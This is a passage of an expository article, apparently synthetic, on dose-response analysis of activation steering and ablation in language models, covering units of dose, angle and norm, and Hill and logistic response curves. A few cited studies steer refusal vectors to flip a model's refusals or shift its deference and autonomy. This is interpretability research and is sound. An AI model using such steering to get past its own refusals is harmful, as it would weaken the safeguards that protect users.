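# Dose-response methods for measuring how model behaviour depends on internal features

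## Features, interventions and response curves

Dose-response methods measure how an effect changes with the amount of its cause. Pharmacologists give a tissue or a patient increasing amounts of a drug, record the effect at each amount and draw a curve through the results. Toxicologists do the same with poisons and pollutants. Researchers now draw very similar curves for large language models by changing a feature by different amounts and recording the model's behaviour at each amount. A feature is a property, such as positive sentiment, that the model represents in its internal numbers.

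Some of what a model represents may have no effect on what it does next, so finding a feature inside a model does not show that any particular behaviour depends on it. A more direct test is to change the feature by degrees and observe how the behaviour responds. Pharmacologists have long experience in interpreting the curves that such tests produce. The question is whether such a curve can measure how much a behaviour relies on a feature.

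### Activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Most current models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). At each token position, every layer computes a list of numbers called its activations. Training fixes the model's weights, but the activations vary with the input. The interventions below change activations while the model runs, without changing the weights.

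The activations that matter most here are in the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a communication channel. The stream starts as the token's embedding, the vector that the model turns each token into. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, called the logits, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

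This additive design makes dosing possible. A researcher can add a vector to the stream much as a layer does, and later layers take it in along with everything else. The vector stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this, so the amount that reaches the output may differ from the amount added.

### Features as directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent properties as directions in activation space. If v̂ is a vector of length one in a feature's direction, the amount of that feature in an activation h is the dot product h·v̂, which is found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, defines a linear feature this way.

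As a two-dimensional example, let v̂ = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and let h = (2, 1). Then h·v̂ = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. If h comes from an ordinary prompt, 2.0 is the feature's native level for that prompt, meaning its value without intervention. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) applied this kind of projection to real models. Several methods of fitting a direction to toy film reviews produced nearly the same direction, and projecting the residual stream onto it gave a "sentiment activation" for each token.

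Models may well represent more features than the stream has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, they do this by using directions that are almost, but not exactly, at right angles to one another. This causes cross-talk. As Zhao shows, a reading along one direction picks up a little of every other active feature, in proportion to the dot product of the two directions. Similarly, a push along v̂ also shifts every feature whose direction is not quite perpendicular to it, and a large push can shift some of them a lot.

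The most established way to find a direction is the difference of means. Researchers collect one set of prompts with the property and another without it, run both through the model, average the activations within each set, and subtract the second average from the first. *Selective Steering* (2026) writes this as d = μ_pos − μ_neg and then divides d by its length. If the positive prompts average (4, 5) and the negative ones (1, 1), then d = (3, 4), its length is 5, and the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8), as in the example above.

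Subtracting the mean activations of one set of texts from those of another gives a vector that includes every difference between the two sets, wanted or not. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions. The resulting vectors still sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion, so the team also removed the main directions in which activations varied on emotionally neutral text.

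A sparse autoencoder needs no such labels. It is a second, much simpler network, which researchers train to rebuild the activations of the first as a sum of few parts. Each of its internal units, or latents, has an activation f_i, and the rebuilt vector x̂ is a weighted sum of fixed directions d_i:

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

x̂ = b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the weights w_i, the offsets b_i and b, and the vectors d_i. The training objective penalises reconstruction error and the total activation of the latents, and the second penalty keeps most latents at zero. The feature's direction is d_i scaled to length one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such networks on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were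 active on a given token.

Neither method guarantees that the model uses the variable it finds. The autoencoders of Templeton and colleagues accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so they may have missed a good deal, and Zhao stresses that a sparse autoencoder gives one useful set of coordinates among many possible ones. The two methods also give different starting points for dosing, because a latent's native level is exactly zero on most tokens, while an activation almost always has some projection, positive or negative, on a difference-of-means direction.

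### Steering and ablation

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation:

h ← h + αv

The coefficient α sets the strength of the intervention, which adds αv to the activation h. With h = (2, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 5, the new activation is (2 + 3, 1 + 4) = (5, 5). The feature's value, the dot product of the activation with v, rises from 2.0 to 7.0. With α = −5, the activation becomes (−1, −3) and the feature's value falls to −3.0. The value changes by exactly α only because v has length one. With the raw difference (3, 4), which has length 5, a coefficient of 1 adds the same vector as α = 5 does with v.

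*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025) built each vector from the difference between a model's activations on two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Adding this vector changed the model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of affection. The paper notes that a researcher can vary the coefficient that scales the vector continuously, whereas prompts are discrete. Anthropic publicly demonstrated the same property in 2024 with *Golden Gate Claude*. As the company turned up one feature of Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's answers began to focus on the Golden Gate Bridge.

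Ablation takes the feature out. The usual formula subtracts the activation's projection onto the direction:

h ← h − (h·v̂)v̂

For h = (2, 1), the projection onto v̂ = (0.6, 0.8) is 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of the result with v̂ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) writes the same operation in matrix form, as x − r rᵀx. The sign of the direction makes no difference, as *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) notes, because v̂ and −v̂ span the same line. Multiplying the subtracted term by a fraction makes ablation gradual as well. Subtracting half of the projection leaves (1.4, 0.2) and reduces the feature's value from 2.0 to 1.0.

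Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, while ablation shifts each one by its native level. For example, a second activation, (5, 0), has a native level of 3.0. Steering with α = 5 raises the level of both activations by 5, whereas ablation lowers the first by 2 and the second by 3. Ablation would not change an activation with no projection on v̂. It removes only what the model itself produced, while steering can push a feature to levels that ordinary text never produces. Zhao therefore interprets ablation as evidence that a feature is necessary for a behaviour on the inputs tested, and steering as evidence that it is sufficient in a given context. Both interpretations are incomplete, because another feature may take over on other inputs, and a steered activation may bypass the computation that normally produces the feature.

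Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, injected and ablated a direction in an open-weight Llama model. Injecting it raised the rate of the target behaviour from 0% to 86%, and ablating it cut the natural rate by more than half. A random direction of equal length had no effect. This control matters because any sufficiently large disturbance might alter a model's output. *Nine Emotion Centroids* used a similar control. Removing an axis for positive and negative emotion lowered the accuracy of three language models at classifying sentiment, while removing a matched random direction did not.

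### The response curve

A pair of results like Jalal-Kamali's shows that a feature matters to a behaviour, but not how the behaviour changes between the two measured points. To find that out, researchers repeat the measurement at a series of doses and plot the response against dose.

Picture such a plot for an invented feature, "joy". The horizontal axis shows the dose, with equal spacing for each doubling: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. The vertical axis shows the share of completions that a judge marks as joyful. With no intervention the share is 10%, and this is the baseline. At dose 1 the curve has barely left it, at 15%. Then comes the rise, through 26% at dose 2, 50% at dose 4 and 74% at dose 8. After that the curve bends over, to 85% at dose 16 and 89% at dose 32, and approaches a plateau at 90%. The midpoint is dose 4, where the response is halfway between baseline and plateau. Halfway need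 not mean 50%: had the plateau been 60%, the midpoint would have been the dose that gives 35%. (The Hill equation, a standard formula in pharmacology, generates these numbers.)

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every steering strength α and had another language model judge whether the target concept was present. Across models and concepts, the share of completions containing the concept followed a mostly S-shaped curve as α increased. They also proved that as α grows, a transformer's logits approach a limit that does not depend on the prompt. A plateau at the top of the curve can therefore mean either that the feature has reached its maximum effect or that the steering has overridden the prompt.

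Features can respond differently to the same kind of intervention. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) reports human ratings of the emotional intensity of steered text. The mean rating for joy rose from 2.57 without steering to 4.63 at a steering strength of 0.30, then fell to 3.83 at 0.35. The mean rating for surprise hardly changed.

### Graded and quantal responses

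The vertical axis of a response curve can show either a graded or a quantal response. A graded response measures the size of an effect, for example as blood pressure, a rating or log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability to the probability of its absence). A quantal response is the share of cases that show an all-or-nothing effect. Toxicologists distinguish the two. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects* separates the magnitude of an effect in an individual from its incidence, which is the share of a population in whom the effect reaches a given size.

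Language model studies report both graded and quantal responses. The emotion ratings are graded, and the mean for disgust rose from 0.75 to 4.86 as strength increased from 0 to 0.35. The preference scores of Sofroniew and colleagues are also graded. They had Claude choose between pairs of activities and computed an Elo rating for each activity, as in chess. Steering with a "blissful" vector raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and a "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports a quantal response by counting the trials in which Claude Opus 4.1 both reported an injected thought and correctly named the injected concept. It did so in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

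Applying a threshold to a graded response makes it quantal and loses information. Suppose three prompts have scores of 0, 1 and 2, and a judge counts any score of 3 or more as a case. A dose that adds 2 to every score raises the mean from 1 to 3 and the number of cases from none to two. A dose that adds 3 makes all three prompts cases. Larger doses keep raising the scores but can't add more cases. The quantal curve therefore plateaus because of how cases are counted, and the plateau is not evidence that the feature's effect has reached a limit.

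The meaning of a response rate also depends on what counts as a case. *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception* contrasts two interpretations of the probability that an individual responds to a dose. Cancer risk assessors often treat everyone as equally susceptible and the outcome as chance. For other toxic effects, the paper argues, the probability reflects real differences between people. Samples from a language model mix the two. A 50% response rate can come from chance in sampling, as when 16 of 32 completions of one prompt show the behaviour, or from differences in susceptibility between prompts, as when six of 12 prompts always show it and six never do.

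### Why one dose is not enough

Many steering experiments report results at a single strength. The table uses two invented features to show what this can hide. It gives the increase in some behaviour over its baseline, in percentage points.

| Dose | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 16 | 19 | 64 |

A researcher who tests only dose 4 will report that features A and B are equally strong, but A has ten times the effect of B at dose 1, and B has more than three times the effect of A at dose 16. Each comparison is correct at its own dose but does not describe the features in general. The ratio of effects would be the same at every dose if both responses were proportional to the dose, but they are not. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) makes the related point, about real data, that a ratio taken at one operating point agrees with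 a ratio of fitted slopes only where the response is linear and proportional, and it rejects that condition based on its own fits.

Published experiments have the same problem. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) compared injecting an emotional state with inducing it by an ordinary prompt. The low dose had a weaker effect than the prompt for gratitude, but a stronger one for a sense of lacking control. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), no single dose would have been a fair test of all five steered traits, because their response curves had different shapes. The effect on autonomy and deference grew with dose until the output abruptly collapsed. Eagerness to use tools got worse at intermediate doses, and only high doses pushed the model into a new stable pattern. Persistence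 and risk calibration only declined.

More doses would show the shape of the curves for A and B, but would not by themselves show which feature the behaviour relies on more, in the sense of how much it would change if the feature changed. That also depends on how far ordinary text moves each feature. A small push to A changes the behaviour, but pushing harder soon adds little. B needs a hard push to have a large effect. If ordinary text never moves either feature by more than 1, B's 64-point effect never occurs in practice, and the behaviour relies more on A. If ordinary text often moves B by 16, the behaviour relies more on B.

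## The dose and its unit

Whether a dose is large or small for a feature depends on how far ordinary text moves that feature. Most steering papers report a coefficient α, which doesn't include this information. An α of 60 can be a small dose in one copy of a model and a very large one in another. To interpret a dose, a reader needs to know its unit, the operation used to apply it, and the layers and tokens that received it.

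### Four units for one intervention

The simplest unit is the raw coefficient, which means little without the vector's length. *Genesis Steering* (2026) measured the lowest dose at which each of several refusal vectors flipped a model's response to a typical prompt. This dose varied little between vectors when each was scaled to length one. In one of the models, the original vectors had lengths between 2.8 and 5.9, and the same doses expressed as coefficients on those vectors ranged from about 0.8 to 2.5. Comparing these raw coefficients would have made the longer vectors look more efficient just because of their length.

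Scaling the vector to length one makes α a distance in activation space, but activations vary in length. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) steered a Qwen model with α between 40 and 60. Storing the model's weights in four bits each had raised the typical norm (length) of the residual stream at layer 10 to about 430, from about 50 in uncompressed models. An α of 60 was therefore about 14% of the norm, the same share as an α of 7 without compression.

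For this reason many researchers state the dose as a multiple of the residual-stream norm. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) varies the raw coefficient and also reports this ratio. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses each token's own norm, so a strength of 0.1 always adds a vector one tenth as long as the activation. With a fixed coefficient on unscaled vectors, the relative dose can vary. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found that such a coefficient shifted activations by 12% to 27% of the norm in Qwen3 models of different sizes.

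The norm measures the whole activation, though, and one feature usually accounts for a small part of it. The standard deviation of the feature's native levels is a more specific unit. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, asked models whether a proposed answer was correct and fitted a direction that separated correct from incorrect answers. They added this direction three quarters of the way through each model, at seven doses from −1 to +1 standard deviations. When the permitted replies were Yes and No, each standard deviation raised the logit of "Yes" relative to "No" by 2.39. Random directions and directions fitted to shuffled labels changed the relative logit by less than 0.01. Over the whole range of doses, the share of "correct" verdicts rose by only 9.3 percentage points, presumably because few verdicts were close. Doses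 this small keep most activations near levels that ordinary prompts produce, so the result is direct evidence about how the model normally works.

Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, chose a related unit for a vision-language model that rates earthquake damage in photographs. A dose of 1 was the average difference between the model's activations on frightening scenes and on neutral ones. These differences had lengths of 33 to 59, while the residual norms were 244 to 391, so a dose of 1 in residual norms would have been about seven times as large.

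Sparse-autoencoder latents need a different unit, because a latent is zero on most tokens and its standard deviation mostly reflects how rarely it fires. Templeton and colleagues measured doses in multiples of the highest activation each latent had reached on the training data. They usually tried values between −10 and 10, and found that interesting results typically required levels outside the observed range. The maximum is an unstable unit, because one unusual text can set it and a larger sample can only raise it. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) instead scales its doses by the mean of the nonzero activations.

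One intervention can be converted between all four units. Suppose a researcher adds 2 times a difference-of-means vector of length 6, which moves the activation by 12. The typical activation at that layer has a norm of 80, native levels along the direction have a standard deviation of 4, and a latent with the same direction has a usual maximum of 24. Then

2 × 6 = 0.15 × 80 = 3 × 4 = 0.5 × 24 = 12

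and the dose is 2 as a raw coefficient, 0.15 in residual norms, 3 in standard deviations and 0.5 in latent maxima. At a deeper layer with a norm of 160 and a standard deviation of 12, the same coefficient on the same vector would be a dose of 0.075 norms or 1 standard deviation.

The choice of unit can change which of two features looks stronger. Suppose two features at the same layer both need a push of 12 to produce some effect, but their native levels have standard deviations of 4 and 12. Measured in residual norms, they are equally potent. Measured in standard deviations, the first needs a dose of 3 and the second a dose of 1, so the second looks stronger. The model's reliance on a feature depends on how far ordinary text moves it, so the standard deviation is the better unit for judging reliance. However, the standard deviation depends on the prompts. If the property hardly varies across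 them, the standard deviation is small and every dose looks large.

### Adding, clamping, rotating and partial ablation

Where addition shifts the feature's level equally at every token, clamping sets it to a chosen level k:

h ← h + (k − h·v̂)v̂

Clamping a feature to k changes its level by k minus the native level, and clamping to zero is the same as full ablation. Rotation turns the activation toward the feature's direction and usually keeps its norm fixed. Partial ablation multiplies the native level by a factor s between 0 and 1. Zhou multiplied the activations of a set of individual neurons by such a factor, using s = 0 for knockout and values above 1 for amplification.

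The table shows the feature's level after each operation at two invented tokens.

| Operation | Native level 0, norm 10 | Native level 4, norm 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 |
| Add 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Clamp to 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rotate to a cosine of 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Ablate half | 0 | 2 |

Adding, clamping and rotating give the same result at the token with no native activity, where ablation does nothing, but all four differ at the other token. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) points out that addition puts no lower bound on the feature's value, so a token that starts far below zero can still be below zero after a positive dose. Clamping removes that variation, but it raises the feature most at the tokens where it was weakest.

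The settings of these operations are not interchangeable. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* varies an angle for one baseline method and an interpolation weight for two others, and notes that neither corresponds directly to the additive strength. The results are easier to compare, because a researcher can measure the feature's level, or its alignment with the activation, after any of the operations.

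### Angle and norm

Adding a vector usually turns the activation toward the feature's direction and also changes the activation's norm. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separate these two effects. They write the activation as its norm r times a unit vector u, and measure alignment as c = u·v̂. This is the cosine of the angle between the activation and the feature's direction v̂, so it can't exceed 1.

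If the activation starts at a right angle to v̂, the alignment after steering depends only on the ratio g of the added length to the norm. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, gives the formula:

cos θ = g / √(1 + g²)

If an activation has a norm of 80, adding a vector of norm 12 gives g = 0.15, an alignment of 0.15 and a new norm of 81. Adding 80 gives an alignment of 0.71 and a norm of 113. Tripling the dose to 240 raises the alignment only to 0.95, while the norm grows to 253. Liu injected the output directions of single neurons into models of six architectures, and the alignment matched the formula to two decimal places at every dose.

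Transformer layers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before processing it. As Liu argues, this discards the extra norm and keeps the rotation. Equal increases in α therefore change the input to later layers less and less, and a response can level off for purely geometric reasons. This is consistent with the proof by Taimeskhanov and colleagues that the logits approach a limit as α grows.

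Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether an activation's direction or its norm encodes the concept. They trained simple classifiers on activations from seven models, using four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Classifiers given only the direction did about as well as those given the whole activation, and classifiers given only the norm did little better than chance. The norm still affected whether the model kept working under steering. With the alignment held at 0.7, increasing the norm by 20% greatly improved the model's predictions of ordinary text and left the steered behaviour nearly unchanged. Experiments with the same alignment can therefore have different side effects, so a full description of a dose gives both the angle and the norm.

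A single α also produces different angles at different tokens. Adding a vector of length 12 at a right angle turns an activation of norm 80 by 8.5 degrees and one of norm 40 by 16.7 degrees. How much this matters depends on the model. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured norms at the last token of 5,918 question-and-answer texts. Beyond the first three layers, the standard deviation of the norms was at most 8.5% of the mean in its four main models and at most 14.6% in all eight. Aparin and Gaintseva found much larger variation in Gemma models. They also found that the first token of a prompt has an unusual norm in Llama and Qwen models, which measurements at the last token would miss.

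### Layers and token positions

Adding a vector with coefficient α to one layer at the last token of the prompt is a much smaller intervention than adding it with the same coefficient to ten layers at every token. If three neighbouring layers each add 4 along the same direction, and nothing removes it, the total added to the residual stream is 12. A vector added at every token acts directly on each new word, whereas one added only at the end of the prompt can affect later words only through information carried forward from that position.

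In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered refusal-related latents in a small Gemma model with a fixed set of nine coefficients from 0 to 20. They looked for the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. At layer 22, 73 of 100 latents reached this threshold. At layer 24, the output broke down so widely that they left the layer out of their main analysis. They attribute the breakdown to activation norms of about 188 at layer 24, against about 75 at layer 22, which in their view made the same coefficients apply about 2.5 times more force.

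They did not test this explanation, and the arithmetic doesn't clearly support it. Their formula adds the coefficient times the latent's direction, so the push is the same size at both layers and 2.5 times weaker relative to the norm at layer 24. If they also multiplied the coefficient by the norm, the push was 2.5 times larger at layer 24 but the same size relative to the norm. Layer 24 did not receive a larger relative dose in either case, so its breakdown may have another cause. This ambiguity shows why authors should report the norm at each layer and exactly how they apply the coefficient.

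Even in a well-chosen unit, the same dose can have different effects at different layers. When Jang and colleagues had models answer B for "correct" and A for "incorrect", a dose of one standard deviation shifted the logit difference by 0.49 at half the model's depth and by 0.46 at three quarters. At nine tenths, the shift was −0.16, which is in the wrong direction.

The number of layers can itself serve as the dose. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, Kang and Kim (2026) multiply the attention keys of the instruction's tokens instead of adding a vector. These keys help determine how much other tokens draw on the instruction. The first increase in the multiplier shifted the model's representations almost as far as they would go, and further increases did little, probably because attention weights must sum to one and the instruction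 already had most of the weight. Applying the multiplier to more layers shifted the representations smoothly, so Kang and Kim fixed the multiplier and varied the number of layers. This comparison measured representations, so behaviour may not have changed as smoothly. It is still worth checking representations before an experiment on behaviour, because a setting that only switches between two states gives two points rather than a dose-response curve.

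### Dose zero and negative doses

In steering, a dose of zero leaves the feature at its native level, so the baseline response already includes whatever that level contributes. In a typical drug trial, by contrast, a dose of zero means none of the drug is in the body.

Hormones are a closer comparison than most drugs. A patient who takes thyroid hormone adds to whatever the thyroid gland still produces, and the effect depends on the total. Similarly, if a feature has a native level of 2, adding 2, 4 and 8 gives totals of 4, 6 and 10, so doubling the dose less than doubles the total. The comparison is imperfect because a healthy gland produces less when the tablets raise the hormone level, whereas layers before the point of intervention have already run and can't adjust. Later layers may still cancel part of the added amount.

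Setting a feature to zero can push it well below its level in text that lacks the property. Suppose that native levels along a difference-of-means direction run from 5 to 9, and that neutral text averages 6. Ablating the direction sets every token to 0, which for neutral text is an average dose of −6. Clamping the feature to 6 is a better way to test what happens when the property is absent.

A negative dose is partly like an inverse agonist. Some receptors signal at a low rate with no drug attached. An agonist raises this activity, an inverse agonist lowers it, and a neutral antagonist leaves it unchanged but blocks other drugs. A negative dose of a feature can likewise push a response below its baseline. But an inverse agonist can at most silence the receptor, whereas a negative dose can push a feature past zero to the opposite property, for instance from positive to negative sentiment.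 Latents, however, never go below zero on their own, so clamping one to a negative value creates a state that no text produces.

Positive and negative doses of equal size need not have equal and opposite effects. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* used a direction that ran from having control to lacking it and asked simulated people to rate their sense of control from 1 to 7. The mean rating was 4.25 without injection. A dose of +2.5 lowered it by 1.33 points, while −2.5 raised it by only 0.54. For gratitude, +2.5 raised the mean rating from 3.85 to 4.55, while −2.5 had no reliable effect. The study tested only one negative dose for each direction, so the shape of the curve for negative doses is unknown.

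### Calibrating a dose against a real prompt

The priming experiment also suggests a way to express a dose without reference to activations, by finding the injection that has the same effect as a real prompt. After the simulated people wrote about a time they had felt grateful, their mean gratitude rating was 4.85. Injection without the writing task gave mean ratings of 4.55 at a dose of 2.5 and 5.72 at 3.2. Interpolating between these points gives an equivalent dose of about 2.7, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 2.8, for a vector added at three neighbouring layers and at every token. When the feeling measured was lack of control, even the lowest dose had a larger effect than the prompt, so no dose in the tested range was equivalent.

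A dose that matches a prompt on one response may not match it on another. The experiment also measured elevation, the uplifted feeling people get from witnessing kindness. The real prompt gave a mean elevation of 3.70, while injection gave 3.73 at a dose of 1.8 and 4.48 at 2.5. A dose of 2.7 therefore matches the prompt on gratitude but overshoots it on elevation. The match at 1.8 is partly due to the output format. With no injection, elevation was 3.51 without a writing task and 3.12 after a neutral one, so leaving out the writing had itself raised the score. The zero point of a steering curve therefore has to come from runs with the same prompt and output format as the steered runs.

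## The shape of the response curve

A drug's response curve and a steering curve can both be S-shaped, but for different reasons. The Hill equation, which pharmacologists use, gives an S-shape when dose is plotted on a logarithmic scale, whereas the simplest account of steering gives one on a linear scale. Which equation applies determines whether a negative dose is meaningful and whether to compare two curves by a ratio or a difference. The way researchers measure the response can also create an S-shape on its own.

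### The Hill equation

In 1904 Christian Bohr plotted the amount of oxygen bound to haemoglobin against oxygen pressure and obtained an S-shaped curve. According to *Quantification of the Synergism Between HER-Targeted Drugs with Human Blood Serum*, the formula then in use, which Hüfner had proposed in 1890, could not fit such data. A. V. Hill proposed a better one in 1910. *Cooperative Binding* (Stefan and Le Novère, 2013) reports that Hill assumed haemoglobin molecules clump together and each binds one oxygen molecule. *The Hill equation and the origin of quantitative pharmacology* (Gesztelyi, Zsuga and colleagues, 2012) describes Hill's formula as the first quantitative receptor model in pharmacology.

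To derive it, suppose that n molecules of a drug bind to a receptor in a single step. Let x be the concentration of the drug, F the concentration of free receptors and B that of bound ones. Binding then happens at a rate k₁Fxⁿ, because it needs one receptor and n drug molecules to meet, and bound receptors release the drug at a rate k₂B. At equilibrium the two rates are equal, so

B / F = (k₁/k₂) xⁿ

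Call C the concentration at which half the receptors are bound. There B = F, so Cⁿ = k₂/k₁, and the ratio of bound to free receptors is (x/C)ⁿ. The bound fraction θ is therefore

θ = B / (B + F) = xⁿ / (Cⁿ + xⁿ)

The derivation assumes that there is enough of the drug that binding uses up a negligible share of it. It also treats binding as a single event, which *A danger of low copy numbers for inferring incorrect cooperativity degree* calls a gross simplification. In practice, researchers usually fit n as a measure of steepness rather than a count of molecules.

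One more assumption turns binding into an effect. If the response rises in proportion to the bound fraction, from a baseline E₀ by at most Emax, then

E = E₀ + Emax · xⁿ / (Cⁿ + xⁿ)

and C is the midpoint, or EC50. The curve for the invented "joy" feature followed this formula with a baseline of 10%, an Emax of 80 points, a midpoint of 4 and n = 2. At dose 8, (8/4)² = 4, so the fraction is 4/5 and the response is 10 + 64 = 74%.

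Taking logarithms of the ratio of bound to free receptors gives

ln(θ / (1 − θ)) = n (ln x − ln C)

The left side is the log-odds of θ, and the right side is a straight line in ln x. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), converts log-odds t back into a fraction, so the Hill equation is a logistic curve in the logarithm of the dose. Adding a baseline and an Emax gives the four-parameter logistic that pharmacologists routinely fit. Doubling the dose multiplies the odds by 2ⁿ. For the joy feature that factor is 4, and the odds rise from 1/16 at dose 1 to 1 at dose 4 and 64 at dose 32.

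### A logistic curve in the dose itself

Nothing binds to anything when a researcher adds αv to an activation. Suppose a model has to answer Yes or No. The log-odds of Yes against No is the difference between the two tokens' logits. If the model computed each logit as a dot product of the activation h with a fixed vector, w_Yes or w_No, steering would give

log-odds = (w_Yes − w_No) · (h + αv) = b + aα

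where b is the log-odds without steering and a = (w_Yes − w_No) · v. The probability of Yes is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + aα))

This is again a logistic curve, but in α rather than log α, with its midpoint at α = −b/a. Real models normalise their activations and usually have further layers between the intervention and the logits, so the log-odds can only be approximately linear in α.

The table compares the two curves using invented parameter values that give both a midpoint of 4 and the same steepness there. The Hill curve has n = 2, and the other has a = 0.5 and b = −2.

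| Dose | Hill curve | Logistic in dose |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | no meaningful value | 2% |
| 0 | 0% | 12% |
| 2 | 20% | 27% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 80% | 88% |
| 16 | 94% | 99.8% |

The curves are hard to tell apart near the midpoint and differ most at zero and below. The Hill curve is at its bottom at dose zero, which a logarithmic axis cannot show, while the other curve treats zero like any other dose. The Hill formula does not work for negative doses. With n = 2 it would give −4 the same response as +4, and with n = 1.5 it would require the square root of a negative number. This doesn't matter in pharmacology, where doses can't be negative, but in a steering experiment negative doses may be half the data.

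The two curves also shift in different ways. If one drug needs twice the dose of another for every effect, its Hill curve has the same shape on the logarithmic axis but lies ln 2 further to the right. The ratio of the midpoints, which has no unit, summarizes this shift. When log-odds are linear in the dose, a change in b moves every point of the curve by the same amount, so the shift should be reported as a difference in the unit of the dose. For example, if a new prompt moves the midpoint from 2 to −1, the curve has shifted by −3, and the ratio of −0.5 is meaningless.

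Going from 10% to 90% of the maximum effect takes 81^(1/n) times the dose on a Hill curve with coefficient n, which is nine times for n = 2. On a logistic curve with steepness a, the dose must rise by about 4.4/a, or 8.8 units for a = 0.5, wherever the midpoint lies.

### A theory of steering strength

The argument from two logits covers only a choice between two tokens. Taimeskhanov and colleagues extended the analysis to a whole vocabulary, using a model simple enough to solve. They treat a concept as a set of tokens, put every token in exactly one concept, and allow each prompt to contain tokens of only one concept. In their model, a token is more likely after a prompt of its own concept than after a prompt of any other concept. They replace the transformer with one freely adjustable vector for each prompt and a single matrix that turns these vectors into logits, with no attention or normalisation.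 They assume that the trained model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly, and they steer with a difference of means. They acknowledge that real prompts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a list of words.

Under these assumptions, steering multiplies the probability of each token z by e^(αM(z)) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. M(z) is the token's average log-probability after the positive prompts minus its average after the negative ones. It is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for all others.

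Suppose the concept is joy and has two tokens, "ecstatic" with M = 1.8 and "happy" with M = 0.8, while every other token has M = −0.2. Without steering, the model gives "ecstatic" a probability of 1% and "happy" 9%. At α = 2, these probabilities rise to 25.9% and 31.5%. At α = 4, "ecstatic" reaches 83.7%, but "happy" falls back to 13.8%.

The paper's first theorem describes this rise and fall. A token gains probability as long as its M is above the average M of the model's current output, and that average rises as α grows. The average eventually exceeds the M of every token except those with the highest M, which keep gaining probability. Tokens with the lowest M only lose probability. Every other token's probability has a single peak, which comes at a lower α for tokens outside the target concept than for tokens inside it. A researcher who measures only one word's probability may therefore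 see the curve turn down even though the steering is still working as intended.

The probability of the whole concept has no such peak. In the example, "ecstatic" and "happy" together rise from 10% to 57.4% and then 97.5%. The second theorem states that the target concept's total always increases with α, along a curve that the authors write with the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. This is the logistic function stretched to run from −1 to 1, so the result amounts to

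log-odds of the concept = r + ν(α)

where r is the value without steering. The slope of ν is the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it, each weighted by current probabilities. This slope need not be constant. In the example it starts at 1.1 and approaches 2 as "ecstatic" crowds out "happy", so the response climbs to its plateau faster than a logistic curve with the initial slope would. The theorem thus predicts an S-shape, but it gives an exact logistic in α only if the slope stays fixed.

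Other concepts can behave differently. One whose tokens all have lower M than the rest of the vocabulary declines steadily. One that contains neither the highest nor the lowest M loses all its probability at large doses in both directions. (The paper's commentary describes this second kind as returning to its unsteered value, but the formula and the proof give zero.)

A third theorem concerns the cost. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the average of −ln p over the tokens that actually came next, where p is the probability the model gave them. Near α = 0 the loss rises by

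½ V α²

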